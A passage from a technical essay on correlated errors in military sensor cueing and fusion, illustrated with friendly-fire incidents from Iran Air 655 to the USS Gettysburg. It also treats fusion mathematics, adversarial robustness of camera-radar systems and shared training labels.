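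Association is difficult because a measurement doesn't show which object produced it. Kalandros and colleagues describe two common methods. The nearest-neighbour method uses the measurement closest to the tracked object's expected position and discards the others. Probabilistic data association averages all the candidate measurements, giving more weight to those more likely to have come from the object. The nearest-neighbour method is simpler, but it keeps no record of how uncertain the choice was.

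The risk depends on how crowded the area is and how precise the cue is. Suppose there are five other vehicles per square kilometre, scattered at random. If the cue is accurate to within 100 metres, there is about a 15% chance that at least one of them lies within that distance of the cued position. If the cue is 20 seconds old and the target can travel at 15 metres per second, the target could have moved 300 metres, and the chance of another vehicle within that radius is 76%.

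Repeating the cue doesn't always help. Kalandros and colleagues point out that imperfect knowledge of a sensor's location adds the same error to all its measurements. A radar with this fault would direct the camera to the wrong side of the road each time.

### Iran Air Flight 655

In the incidents that follow, crews made combat identifications using radar, electronic interrogation and, in one case, eyesight. None involved image-based ATR. They are useful because official inquiries reconstructed what each crew knew and the order in which they learned it. However, the incidents can't show how often cueing leads to mistakes, since investigators study the identifications that failed and not the many that succeeded.

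On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military also used. US guidance was to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the crew labelled the airliner hostile before they had any evidence of what it was.

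That evidence seemed to come from the ship's IFF equipment, which can receive replies in several modes. Military aircraft use Mode II, while civil and military aircraft both use Mode III. Early in the flight, an operator saw a Mode II reply with the code 1100 and announced that the contact was an F-14. US intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14 fighters. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the airliner was transmitting only in Mode III.

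The probable explanation is an association error. The operator had set the equipment's range gate, the band of distances from which it accepts replies, over Bandar Abbas. The gate did not follow the airliner as it flew towards the ship, so the operator had to move it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry signals unusually far, and the equipment may have picked up a reply from another aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called this possible. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought a military aircraft on the ground was a plausible source but wrote that nobody could verify it. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history command, considers an F-14 on the ground the most likely source.

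The Mode II reply appeared only once, or possibly twice. The ship's main radar system recorded only the airliner's Mode III code. Even so, Crist wrote, the air-defence team was convinced from then on that the aircraft was an F-14. A sailor checked the flight schedule and found no match, which Cox attributes partly to the dark control room, a confusing time difference and the flight's 27-minute delay.

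An officer then told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and gaining speed, which seemed to confirm the threat. The ship's recordings show that the aircraft climbed steadily until the missiles hit it. Investigators could not fully explain the officer's report. Crist favoured a medical team's suggestion of "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress rejects data that conflict with what he already believes.

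Cox gives another explanation, which also involves association. The captain asked about the contact by its track number, 4474. By then the computer had renumbered the airliner 4131 and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier, so the answer "descending" described the jet rather than the airliner. This explanation isn't in the 1988 endorsements. Both explanations could be correct, since stress might explain why an officer repeated a report that his display contradicted.

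Three other crew members also believed the aircraft was descending. Crowe noted that it was "not clear that they had arrived at that conclusion independently". The captain's adviser on air defence admitted he had relied on people he trusted and not on the data. He could have checked the altitude on the console directly in front of him.

Crowe didn't consider the misattributed Mode II reply critical. He argued, reasonably, that the contact would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile" without it, and that the captain would probably have acted the same way. But Crist thought the report of a descent may have been pivotal, and he noted that the officer who made it had no doubt the aircraft was an F-14.

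The frigate *Sides* had also received the report of an F-14, according to Cox. Its captain, David Carlson, aimed his missile radar at the contact, which would probably have made a military pilot with a warning receiver react. The aircraft didn't react, emitted no fighter radar signals and kept climbing, so Carlson correctly judged it to be an airliner. He assumed that the *Vincennes*, with its more advanced radar, had a better picture than he did, and he didn't pass on his assessment.

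### The Black Hawks over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone, and their pilots expected to be the first allied aircrew there that day. They detected two slow, low-flying contacts on radar and reported them to an Airborne Warning and Control System (AWACS) aircraft, which carries a long-range radar and controllers who direct other aircraft. The controllers had tracked the helicopters earlier but didn't warn the pilots that the contacts were friendly.

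The pilots then tried an electronic check. The helicopters were transmitting an IFF code meant for outside the zone, so the first interrogation found no match. A second, encrypted mode gave the lead pilot a friendly indication briefly, then nothing. The Air Force's accident investigation board could not establish why this mode failed.

The pilots next flew past the helicopters to identify them by eye, a different kind of sensor that a wrong transponder code could not affect directly. But the Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks on stub wings, which made them look more like the Soviet-built Hind helicopters that Iraq flew. The lead pilot made a fast pass, reported Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman said he saw two helicopters. The lead pilot took this as confirmation that they were Hinds, and both fighters fired.

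Clemans cites the case as a breakdown in combat identification, even though the pilots had coordinated with the AWACS aircraft. The case also shows how the selection effect applies to friendly aircraft. Pilots don't need a visual check if the electronic one succeeds, so the friendly aircraft they have to identify by eye are mainly those whose electronic identification has failed. That failure also gives the pilots a reason to expect an enemy before they look.

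An observer who expects a target will tend to accept weaker evidence of one. Suppose a camera operator normally recognizes 90% of targets and falsely flags 5% of non-targets. After hearing "possible launcher" from the radar crew, the operator accepts weaker evidence, and false alarms rise to 15%. If the evidence follows the normal distributions used earlier, detections rise to about 97%. A confirmation now multiplies the odds of a target by about 6.5 instead of 18.

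Lowering the standard may be sensible if missing a launcher would have very serious consequences. But a commander who doesn't know that the radar's report influenced the confirmation may mistakenly give it the usual weight.

### USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 fighter from its own carrier group in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and missiles at the group, and the cruiser's crew mistook the returning jet for an anti-ship missile. Both aviators ejected and survived. The cruiser also fired a second missile, which narrowly missed another F/A-18.

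Two systems that should have identified the jets as friendly were unreliable. The Link 16 data network, which shares the positions of friendly units, had been down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The Navy investigation quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* found that the ship's IFF equipment sometimes displayed out-of-date replies and sometimes failed to match replies with the radar tracks shared by other units.

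The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift took over the control room while the jets were returning and didn't know about the IFF fault. The jets appeared on the shift's screens as unknown contacts. Air Force Times adds that observers on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. Investigators blamed, among other things, "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

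A missing reply is much weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile if the equipment is faulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an approaching aircraft is equally likely to be friendly or hostile, and that hostile aircraft never send a valid reply. If the system detects replies from 98% of friendly aircraft, an aircraft with no detected reply has only a 2% chance of being friendly. If faults reduce the detection rate to 50%, that chance rises to 33%. An operator who doesn't know about the faults will still treat the missing reply as strong evidence of an enemy. The belief that all friendly aircraft had landed would have made it seem even less likely that the aircraft was friendly.

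Other sources of information were limited too. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing. An early-warning aircraft overhead was also having radar problems. Still, the investigators concluded that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to the captain, and they didn't blame the shootdown on equipment alone. The Washington Times refers to "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets were friendly. According to Janes, the Navy also blamed too little joint training and weak backup among the crew. The cruiser had operated with its carrier group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown.

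The IFF fault affected more than one ship. A senior Navy officer told reporters that it had turned out to be "across the board". Two cruisers with the same faulty software would not have provided independent checks on a returning jet, even if both had reported it as an unknown contact.

### Patriot batteries and the jets over Kuwait

US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The first was a British Tornado, whose two crew members died after a battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. British investigators found that the Tornado's IFF had probably lost power and that the battery's criteria for such missiles were too broad. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after operators mistook his jet for an enemy missile. Clemans describes a third misidentification, in which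 a crew under mortar fire switched its battery to automatic operation and took cover. The battery's radar locked on to an American F-16, which fired and destroyed the radar dish.

It is less clear what brought down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026. All six crew members ejected safely. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired at them by mistake. Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* notes that Reuters could not verify this account.

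*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, September 2026) reports that the US Congressional Research Service lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses. That broadly settles who was responsible, but it doesn't explain the misidentification. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) says that Kuwaiti forces declared the jets hostile when they appeared on radar. If so, the jets may have already been labelled hostile when the pilot took off or turned towards them. But the claim is third-hand, and NDTV notes that it is unclear whether the American jets had their IFF switched on.

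### Weakening the link, and what it costs

The most direct remedy is to let the second sensor search without a cue for part of the time. A camera can then find objects that the radar has missed and provide the comparisons missing from the logs. However, this search takes up camera time. If the camera spends 10% of its time on it, it can complete the nine-minute sweep described above only once every 90 minutes, and a launcher could arrive, fire and leave in between.

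Unprompted search is also a slow way to measure the radar's misses when targets are rare. With one target per 1,000 objects and a radar that misses 10% of targets, the camera would have to examine about 10,000 objects to find one target the radar missed. Testers would do better to hide their own vehicles at known positions in the area and count how many each sensor finds.

To reduce the effect of expectation, engineers can withhold the provisional class from the second observer. The camera operator receives a position but not the words "possible launcher", and records a judgement before seeing what the radar crew thought. For a classifier, the equivalent is to use the same threshold for every object and store the score before combining it with anything else. But this also removes useful help when time can be short, because someone who knows what to look for can choose a better angle or magnification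 and may recognize a half-hidden launcher sooner. On the *Vincennes*, according to Crist, the captain had less than a minute to make the final decision.

Even a position alone is a hint, since the operator knows that something caused the cue. Engineers could weaken the hint by mixing in random positions. If one cue in five is random, the camera has to examine 25% more positions to check the same number of radar detections. None of these measures removes the selection effect. In the worked example, an operator who knows nothing about the radar's classification may still falsely confirm 20% of the objects the radar passes on, because they actually resemble launchers.

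Association needs its own check, separate from identifying the object. One method is to accept a match only if the camera's object lies within a set distance of the cued position. Suppose the errors in the cue follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 metres in each direction. A limit of 100 metres rejects about 14% of correct matches. A limit of 150 metres rejects only about 1%, but it raises the risk of a wrong match. With five other vehicles per square kilometre, the chance that at least one lies within the limit rises from about 15% to 30%.

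Repeating the measurement after the object has moved can separate the candidates without a stricter limit. If the receiver moves to one side, two vehicles that were on the same bearing will usually appear on different ones. On the *Vincennes*, the operator could have moved the range gate onto the airliner and interrogated it again. Both checks take time, and someone would also have had to doubt the first reply to make the second check.

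After the airliner was shot down, Crowe recommended a display that would show whether a contact was climbing or descending, because the ship's large screens could not show altitude in real time. He also wanted senior officers to confirm important reports, especially those arriving just before a decision to fire. Since the *Gettysburg* shootdown, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis combat system, which its cruisers and destroyers use, and has begun 15 training initiatives, according to The War Zone. Repairs to IFF software should reduce the number of friendly aircraft that appear as unknown. Crews will still need to know when the equipment is faulty, because they cannot otherwise judge what a missing reply means.

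## How fusion algorithms create shared errors

Cueing can introduce a shared error before the second sensor has measured anything, and fusion can introduce one afterwards, when software combines the two sensors' measurements into one answer. Engineers can combine raw data, features or decisions, and that choice determines whether there are still two separate identifications to compare.

### What each level keeps and discards

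Suppose the camera's classifier gives the vehicle beside the wood a 90% probability of being a launcher, and the thermal imager's classifier gives it 20%. A decision-level system keeps both probabilities, so an analyst can see the conflict and testers can count how often both classifiers are wrong about the same object. Decision-level fusion also needs little bandwidth and doesn't require developers to modify the original classifiers, according to *A testbed for architecture and fidelity trade studies* (2007).

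A network trained jointly on both images might output 70% for the same vehicle. It doesn't produce separate camera and thermal results, so nobody can check whether the two agree. *Boundary-Aligned Contribution Routing for Robust Optical–SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places the end of the separation between sensors at the first learned operation that mixes their values. Storing two sets of features side by side preserves the separation, because later software can still tell which values came from which sensor.

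One test compared placing a router, a small module that turns each sensor's contribution up or down, just before and just after the point where the sensors' data are mixed. The detector was scored by mean average precision, which here runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. It scored 83.7 with the router before mixing and 77.2 with the router after. When the SAR image was missing, the scores were 55.7 and 42.3, respectively. The influence of a bad input is harder to remove after mixing.

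However, keeping the sensors' verdicts separate can prevent a system from detecting some decoys. Suppose someone builds a half-size model of a 10-metre launcher. To a camera, the model at 2 km looks as wide as the real launcher at 4 km, and a radar that measures only distance can't tell a model from a real launcher. A system with both measurements can multiply the apparent width by the distance to get the true width. If each sensor passes on only its own probability of "launcher", the system can't do this calculation.

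*DISCERN* (2026), a paper on combining medical measurements, proves that this loss can be total. In its example, each of two measurements has the same distribution in both classes, but the measurements have a positive correlation ρ in one class and −ρ in the other. Each measurement alone gives a 50% probability for either class, so any rule that combines only those two probabilities is wrong half the time. A classifier that uses both measurements directly has an error rate of arccos(ρ)/π, which is about 14% when ρ is 0.9.

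Real sensors are rarely so extreme. *Deep learning-based astronomical multimodal data fusion* (2026), a review, concludes that feature-level fusion often works better where the interaction between data types matters, and that decision-level fusion does poorly if each channel is weak on its own. But *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025), which compared ways of detecting wildlife in visible and thermal images, found that decision-level fusion beat early fusion for its main class, occupied nests, partly because the two sensors' false alarms were largely uncorrelated. A simple decision tree using both detectors' outputs caught 90% of the false alarms. These results support premise 3, although nobody was deliberately trying to cause false alarms.

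Some military developers use both levels. *Fusion-based Target Recognition Systems*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes a system with "flexible decision-level fusion and high performance feature-level fusion". It claims that fusion can significantly outperform single-sensor recognition in accuracy, but that claim does not address whether errors are independent.

### Multiplying evidence that overlaps

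Decision-level software often multiplies the sensors' likelihood ratios as if their errors were independent, which in the earlier example turned a 34% chance of a target into a reported 77%. When the sensors pass on scores instead of yes-or-no outputs, the overconfidence has a simple form. Suppose n sensors separate the classes equally well, their scores follow normal distributions of equal spread, and every pair of scores has correlation r within each class. Then:

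log likelihood ratio assuming independence = (1 + (n − 1)r) × correct log likelihood ratio

For four sensors with a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 2.5. If the correct likelihood ratio is 10, the software reports 10 to the power of 2.5, or about 316. For an object with a 1% prior chance of being a target, the correct updated probability is 9%, but the software reports 76%. The ranking of objects stays correct, so a test that checks only the ranking will not reveal the problem.

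The same error arises when one classifier looks at an object repeatedly. *Bayesian Decision-Level Fusion Algorithm for Addressing Correlated Inputs* (2025) points out that the object's pose can affect each declaration in the same way, even if the classifier treats every look separately. In an extreme case, the classifier flags 90% of targets and 5% of non-targets on the first look, then repeats the same answer on every later look because nothing has moved. If 1 in 1,000 objects is a target, one detection implies a 1.8% chance of a target. Five detections still imply 1.8%, but software that treats them as independent will multiply the odds by 18 (90% / 5%) five times and report more than 99.9%.

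One remedy is to put the common cause into the calculation. If v is the viewing angle and two sensors' errors are independent at any fixed angle, the joint probability of their outputs x₁ and x₂ is:

P(x₁, x₂ | class) = sum over v of P(x₁ | class, v) × P(x₂ | class, v) × P(v)

Suppose one in ten non-targets is seen from an angle that makes it look like a launcher. Each sensor falsely flags non-targets 41% of the time at that angle and 1% at other angles. The average false-alarm rate is still 5%, but both sensors flag the same non-target 1.69% of the time. If each sensor detects 90% of targets at any angle, the likelihood ratio for a double detection is about 48, instead of the 324 that independence would give. With 1 target per 1,000 objects, the chance that an object flagged by both sensors is a target is 4.6% instead of 24%.

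If the software can measure the angle, it recovers much of the lost value. After a double detection, the chance of a target is then 89% at a harmless angle and 0.5% at the misleading one. The 2025 algorithm takes a similar approach, estimating the unknown parameters and the class together, and was tested on simulated measurements. Maurer and colleagues also modelled the viewing angle in their cone-and-cylinder test. The best performer needed only four radar features and was right 99.9% of the time, but the simulated data had no noise and the same data was used for training and testing, which they acknowledge could make the result too optimistic.

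This remedy requires error rates for each class at each angle, and for every other cause that matters. Any cause the developers leave out still produces overconfidence. They can instead model the correlations between outputs without explaining them, as *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) does for sensors that give yes-or-no answers. For n sensors, that requires a correlation coefficient for every pair, every group of three and so on, or 2ⁿ − n − 1 coefficients per class. Two sensors need one, three need four, and four need 11. These coefficients are hard to measure because joint errors are rare, and a deceiver can change them.

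### Counting one detection twice

Double counting happens when software treats one piece of evidence as two. Suppose again that 1 object in 1,000 is a target and that each sensor has a likelihood ratio of 18, with independent errors. A calculation might go wrong as follows:

1. The radar flags an object, which raises its probability of being a target from 0.1% to 1.8%.
2. The radar sends the position and the 1.8% to the camera system as a cue.
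3. The camera also flags the object. Its software starts from 1.8% and correctly arrives at about 24%.
4. The fusion software receives the camera's 24% and the radar's original detection. It treats them as separate reports, multiplies by 18 again and arrives at about 85%.

No sensor made a mistake, and the radar and camera errors were independent. The extra confidence came entirely from counting the radar's detection twice. If the camera system had sent its own likelihood ratio instead of a final probability, the fusion software could have combined it correctly with the radar's evidence. Reports could also list the detections they are based on, but every system in the chain would have to preserve that list, which takes bandwidth and may require changes to older equipment.

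A generated image can cause a less obvious kind of double counting. *Towards Robust Optical—SAR Object Detection under Missing Modalities* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to reconstruct a missing optical or SAR image from the one that is available. Because the reconstruction may be wrong, the detector estimates its reliability and gives unreliable regions less influence, which may help the detector keep working. But a SAR image reconstructed from a photograph contains no radar measurement of the scene, and an operator who sees both inputs listed as present could mistake it for independent confirmation.

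### Covariance intersection

For estimates such as position and velocity, engineers have a method that is safe even if they don't know how much the reports overlap. Suppose two systems report positions x₁ and x₂, with covariance matrices P₁ and P₂ that describe the size and direction of their likely errors. Covariance intersection combines them like this:

P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹

x = P(ωP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹x₂)

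The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and software usually chooses the value that makes the combined covariance P smallest. The standard formula for independent estimates is the same except that both weights are 1. Here the weights add up to 1, so repeating a report can't create extra precision. If neither P₁ nor P₂ understates its system's error, P won't understate the combined error either, however the two systems' errors are correlated.

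Suppose an aircraft reports a vehicle's position with a standard deviation of 50 metres, and the report passes around a network and comes back three times. Software that assumes independence treats the four copies as four measurements and wrongly reduces the standard deviation to 25 metres, whereas covariance intersection leaves it at 50 metres.

Covariance intersection is still useful when the two estimates are accurate in different directions. If a radar is accurate to 10 metres in range and 100 metres across the line of sight, and a camera has the opposite strengths, covariance intersection gives about 14 metres in both directions. Fusion that assumes independent errors would give about 10 metres, so the guarantee comes with some loss of accuracy. The loss is larger if two independent reports are each accurate to 50 metres in every direction. Fusion that assumes independence would then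 reach 35 metres, while covariance intersection stays at 50.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), a study of language models that combine evidence, mentions a refinement called the split covariance intersection filter. The filter separates independent error from error whose correlation is unknown. It should therefore waste less information, but using it requires knowing how to divide the error.

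Covariance intersection does not apply to class labels, because "launcher" and "lorry" have no average and no covariance matrix of this kind. The same study lists idempotent rules for combining beliefs, under which combining a belief with itself leaves it unchanged. A simple idempotent rule for likelihood ratios is to average their logarithms, so two reports with a ratio of 18 still give 18. This stops the cue from being counted twice, but it also ignores a real second detection. In the example, the probability then falls from the correct 24% back to 1.8%.

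### When one sensor dominates

A network trained jointly on two sensors can still rely mostly on one of them. Suppose a network adds the scores from its camera and radar branches and converts the sum into a probability p. Training compares p with the label y, which is 1 for a target and 0 for a non-target. With the usual measure of error, the correction to each branch's score is proportional to p − y.

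At the start of training, p is about 0.5, so the correction for a target has a size of 0.5. If the camera data is easier to learn from and the camera branch soon brings p to 0.98, the correction shrinks to 0.02. The radar branch then receives only one twenty-fifth of the original signal, even if it has barely begun to recognize launchers.

Results from Zhang and colleagues fit this explanation. They trained detectors on complete pairs of optical and SAR images, then tested them with one image in each pair replaced by zeros. On SpaceNet6-OTD, a dataset of oil tanks, a detector called CFT scored 97.5 with both images, 83.6 without SAR and 19.8 without the optical image. Zhang and colleagues caution that such results partly reflect the lack of blank images in training.

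Even so, the SAR images contained far more information than the original detector used. When Zhang and colleagues added a router and sometimes withheld a sensor during training, the score with SAR alone rose from 19.8 to 79.2. The imbalance also depends on the data. On M4-SAR, a larger dataset with six object classes, the original CFT scored 87.6 with both images but only 35.3 without SAR, so it needed SAR too.

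### Attacks through a single input

If one sensor dominates, an opponent may need to disturb only that one. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*. They used five systems that fuse a car's camera and radar, two for detecting objects and three for estimating depth. They corrupted one sensor's data at a time in recorded scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. They blurred or distorted the camera images in eight ways. For the radar, they added false points, removed real ones or changed the measured distances.

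The table gives the detection scores, this time on a scale from 0 to 1. The undisturbed scores differ between the camera and radar tests, so scores should be compared only within each row.

| Detector and disturbance | Undisturbed | Disturbed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRN, strongest vertical motion blur on camera | 0.473 | 0.354 | −25% |
| RADIANT, strongest vertical motion blur on camera | 0.363 | 0.272 | −25% |
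| CRN, false radar points added (50%) | 0.575 | 0.537 | −7% |
| RADIANT, false radar points added (50%) | 0.380 | 0.372 | −2% |
| CRN, radar points removed (70%) | 0.575 | 0.559 | −3% |
| RADIANT, radar points removed (70%) | 0.380 | 0.370 | −3% |

Depth estimation suffered more. Under the strongest vertical blur, one system's average error grew fivefold. In the radar tests, the largest distance error tested, 200%, raised the depth systems' average errors by only 13–21%, but the two disturbances are too different for a fair comparison.

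Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the systems' design. Camera images are denser than radar data, so the networks rely more on the camera. Object detectors of this kind commonly propose objects from the camera image first and keep only the radar points that match a proposal. This discards many false points, but it also prevents the radar from adding an object the camera missed, just as a cued camera can't find what the radar missed. Some designs also fall back on the camera when radar support is weak. They might accept a rubber launcher with no radar echo, because they would treat the missing echo as missing data instead of evidence against a launcher.

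The camera results may understate the damage, because the team altered only the front camera's images and nuScenes has six cameras around the car. Under several kinds of severe blur, CRN's score levelled off near 0.353 and RADIANT's near 0.271. If those scores cover all six views, the front view may have been almost useless by then, and the five unaltered views may have kept the scores from falling further.

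The study doesn't show that radar attacks are harmless. Blurring an image and adding 50% more radar points are not equally strong disturbances, and the attacks were designed to lower overall performance, not to create a false vehicle at a chosen place. A deceiver who knew how the network filters radar points could place false points where they would pass the filter.

### Training with a sensor withheld

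Developers can reduce dominance by blanking one input in some training examples, so that the network has to learn from the other. Zhang and colleagues blanked the optical image in 20% of examples and the SAR image in another 20%. For a detector called CSSA on M4-SAR, this raised the score from 28.8 to 38.2 without the SAR image and from 13.1 to 18.7 without the optical image. But in normal use, with both images available, the score fell from 83.6 to 62.7.

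Adding the router brought the score with both images back to 83.7 and improved the others to 55.7 and 26.3. But when the team trained another detector with each sensor blanked half the time, the network never received a complete pair, and training failed.

An operator can get roughly separate verdicts from a network trained this way by running it once with each input blanked. These verdicts are less separate than those of two classifiers, because they come from one network with shared parts and the same training labels. Withholding a sensor during training prepares the network for a missing image, but a clear image of a convincing decoy is a harder problem.

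### Misaligned data

Fusion requires the measurements to refer to the same place at the same time. A camera pointing only 0.1 degrees off misplaces an object 10 km away by about 17 metres, and a one-second clock error misplaces a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second by 15 metres. Zhao and colleagues say well-aligned optical and SAR pairs are hard to obtain because of viewing geometry, different acquisition times and the different ways the images form.

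To isolate the effect, Zhang and colleagues slid the SAR image sideways relative to the optical image and wrapped the edge round, so that every pixel value survived. Both images remained as clear as before. The detector's score fell as the shift grew:

| Shift in pixels | Without router | With router |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.2 | 64.1 |
| 4 | 55.8 | 62.0 |
| 8 | 51.6 | 59.3 |
| 16 | 43.2 | 53.8 |

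Sixteen pixels is about 3% of the images' 512-pixel width. Checking each sensor separately would have found nothing wrong, yet the fused score fell by about a quarter. The router limited the drop by reducing the SAR contribution from 0.78 to 0.39, so the system was moving back towards a single sensor. An operator who wants confirmation from two sensors would need to see that change.

Even without a deliberate shift, adding a second sensor can increase a detector's error. Zhang and colleagues counted how often the error was higher with both images than with the better one alone. This happened in 21–29% of cases for detectors trained with sensors sometimes withheld, and routers reduced it to 13–17%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that imperfect alignment and other mismatches between intact images cause the increase.

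Decision-level fusion tolerates small shifts better because it has to match whole objects instead of pixels. *Fusion or Confusion?* counts this among its advantages and notes that detections may be usable even if their boxes don't fully overlap. Larger shifts cause the wrong pairings described earlier. Maurer and colleagues give the example of an interceptor missile whose position and pointing errors offset all of its infrared tracks from the radar's tracks by the same amount. Software can look for the one shift that makes the two patterns of tracks match, but only if there are several objects, because a single object doesn't form a pattern.

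Software can also pair objects by their apparent class, because two views of one launcher should both look like a launcher. Maurer and colleagues tested pairing three objects by features alone. The probability of the correct pairing reached 0.9 by the second measurement with highly informative sensors, but with weakly informative ones it rose from about 0.17 to only 0.5 after 12 measurements.

Pairing detections by class can make sensors appear to agree when they have flagged different objects. Suppose a camera and a radar observe the same ten lorries, and each wrongly flags one, chosen independently and at random, as a launcher. They will flag the same lorry only 10% of the time, but software that pairs the two detections because both are labelled as launchers will report agreement every time. It uses the labels twice, first to pair the detections and then to confirm the class. Estimating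 the pairing and the classes together can avoid this.

Some alignment errors cause no disagreement between sensors. If the camera and radar on one aircraft get their position from the same faulty navigation unit, they will place the launcher at the same wrong spot. Covariance intersection won't correct this, because both estimates contain the same offset and neither stated covariance allows for it. Finding the error requires a landmark or another source of position.

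### Reporting conflict instead of averaging it away

If a camera gives a 95% probability of a launcher and a thermal imager gives 5%, their average is 50%, the same as if both had given 50%. Two readings of 50% provide little information, but readings of 95% and 5% mean that at least one sensor is badly wrong or that the two are observing different objects.

Multiplying probabilities can hide conflict even more thoroughly. Suppose the camera's classifier assigns 99% to "launcher" and 1% to "crane", while the thermal classifier assigns 99% to "tractor" and 1% to "crane". If the software multiplies the probabilities for each class and rescales the products to add up to 100%, "crane" gets 100%. Both classifiers assigned it a very low probability, but it is the only class to which neither assigned zero.

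Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to ordinary probability that can assign belief to groups of classes, includes a measure of this problem. Maurer and colleagues define k as the total belief that the two sources assign to incompatible answers, and the weight of conflict as −ln(1 − k). In the crane example, k is 0.9999 and the weight is 9.2. If both classifiers had given 99% to "launcher" and 1% to "crane", the weight would have been only 0.02. The theory's standard combination rule also removes the conflict by rescaling the remaining belief, so the software has to report the weight with the result.

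For measured quantities, Zhou and colleagues propose dividing the difference between two estimates by the sum of their uncertainties. If a camera measures an object's distance as 60 metres, give or take 5, and a radar measures it as 80 metres, give or take 1, the 20-metre difference is more than three times the combined uncertainty of 6 metres. That suggests a fault, an attack or a wrong pairing, but doesn't show which sensor to trust. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing both measurements with a prediction from earlier frames, although a deception present from the start would distort the prediction too.

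Reporting every conflict also creates work. In the earlier example of 100,000 objects, 1,000 of them targets, two sensors with independent errors would disagree about roughly 9,600 objects, of which only 180 would be targets. Raising the reporting threshold would reduce this work but hide some of the conflicts that deception causes.

Zhou and colleagues also suggest keeping camera-only, radar-dominant and fused pathways side by side, so that the system can switch when one sensor degrades. This would preserve some of the separate classifications that a jointly trained network lacks, but it would require more computing, and they haven't tested it. Khan and colleagues warn that attackers can target the software that reconciles conflicting sensors, and a switch between pathways would give them another such target. An attacker might make the radar look unreliable to push the system onto the camera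 that a decoy was built to fool.

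## How common training labels make sensors agree on the wrong answer

Cueing and fusion link the sensors' errors while a system is running, but training can link them before it runs. If developers train a camera classifier and a radar classifier on the same wrong labels, both can make the same mistake without sharing any hardware, cue or fusion software. This part of premise 5 is hard to check, because developers usually measure errors against the same labels.

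### One label for several sensors

The simplest way to share labels is to annotate each aligned pair of images once. *NTIRE 2021 Multi-modal Aerial View Object Classification Challenge* (Liu, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition that provided 285,772 such training pairs from the UNICORN dataset. Each pair consists of an optical image and a SAR image of roughly the same patch of ground, with one label from a list of ten civilian vehicle classes. The organisers scored every entry against reference labels from the same list.

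Sensors can also share labels without having matching images. In *Cross-modal learning for SAR target recognition using optical vision foundation models*, Hirsch, Hopgood and colleagues (2026) worked with a later version of UNICORN. They used a network trained on photographs to compute an average description of each vehicle class, then trained a SAR classifier to bring its description of each radar image close to the average for its class. Accuracy over the ten classes rose from 29.8% with SAR training alone to 33.3%. The trained classifier doesn't need photographs to run, but its description of a bus still depends on which photographs someone labelled as buses.

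Annotators often prefer to work on photographs because radar images are harder to read. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *M4-SAR*, describe how they labelled the dataset of that name, which Zhang and colleagues used in the fusion tests described earlier:

1. Annotators labelled 5% of the cloud-free photographs by hand.
2. The team trained a detector on those labels and used it to propose labels for another 5%.
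3. People corrected the proposals, and the team retrained the detector on the enlarged set.
4. The team repeated the cycle until every photograph had labels, then projected the labels onto the SAR images.

If a person mistakes a water tank for an oil tank, or overlooks the detector's mistake, the error passes to both sensors. The two images in a pair could be up to ten days apart, so Wang and colleagues included only static objects such as bridges and oil tanks. A launcher might drive away between the two images, leaving a SAR image of bare ground labelled "launcher". A visible camera and a thermal imager on the same mount record the scene at the same time, which avoids this problem and makes it even easier to copy labels between them.

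Some labels come from existing records. According to IQT's *SpaceNet 6 Expanded Dataset Release*, the building outlines in SpaceNet 6, a dataset for radar and fusion research, come from a separate Dutch building dataset. A building missing from that source would be missing from the labels for every sensor.

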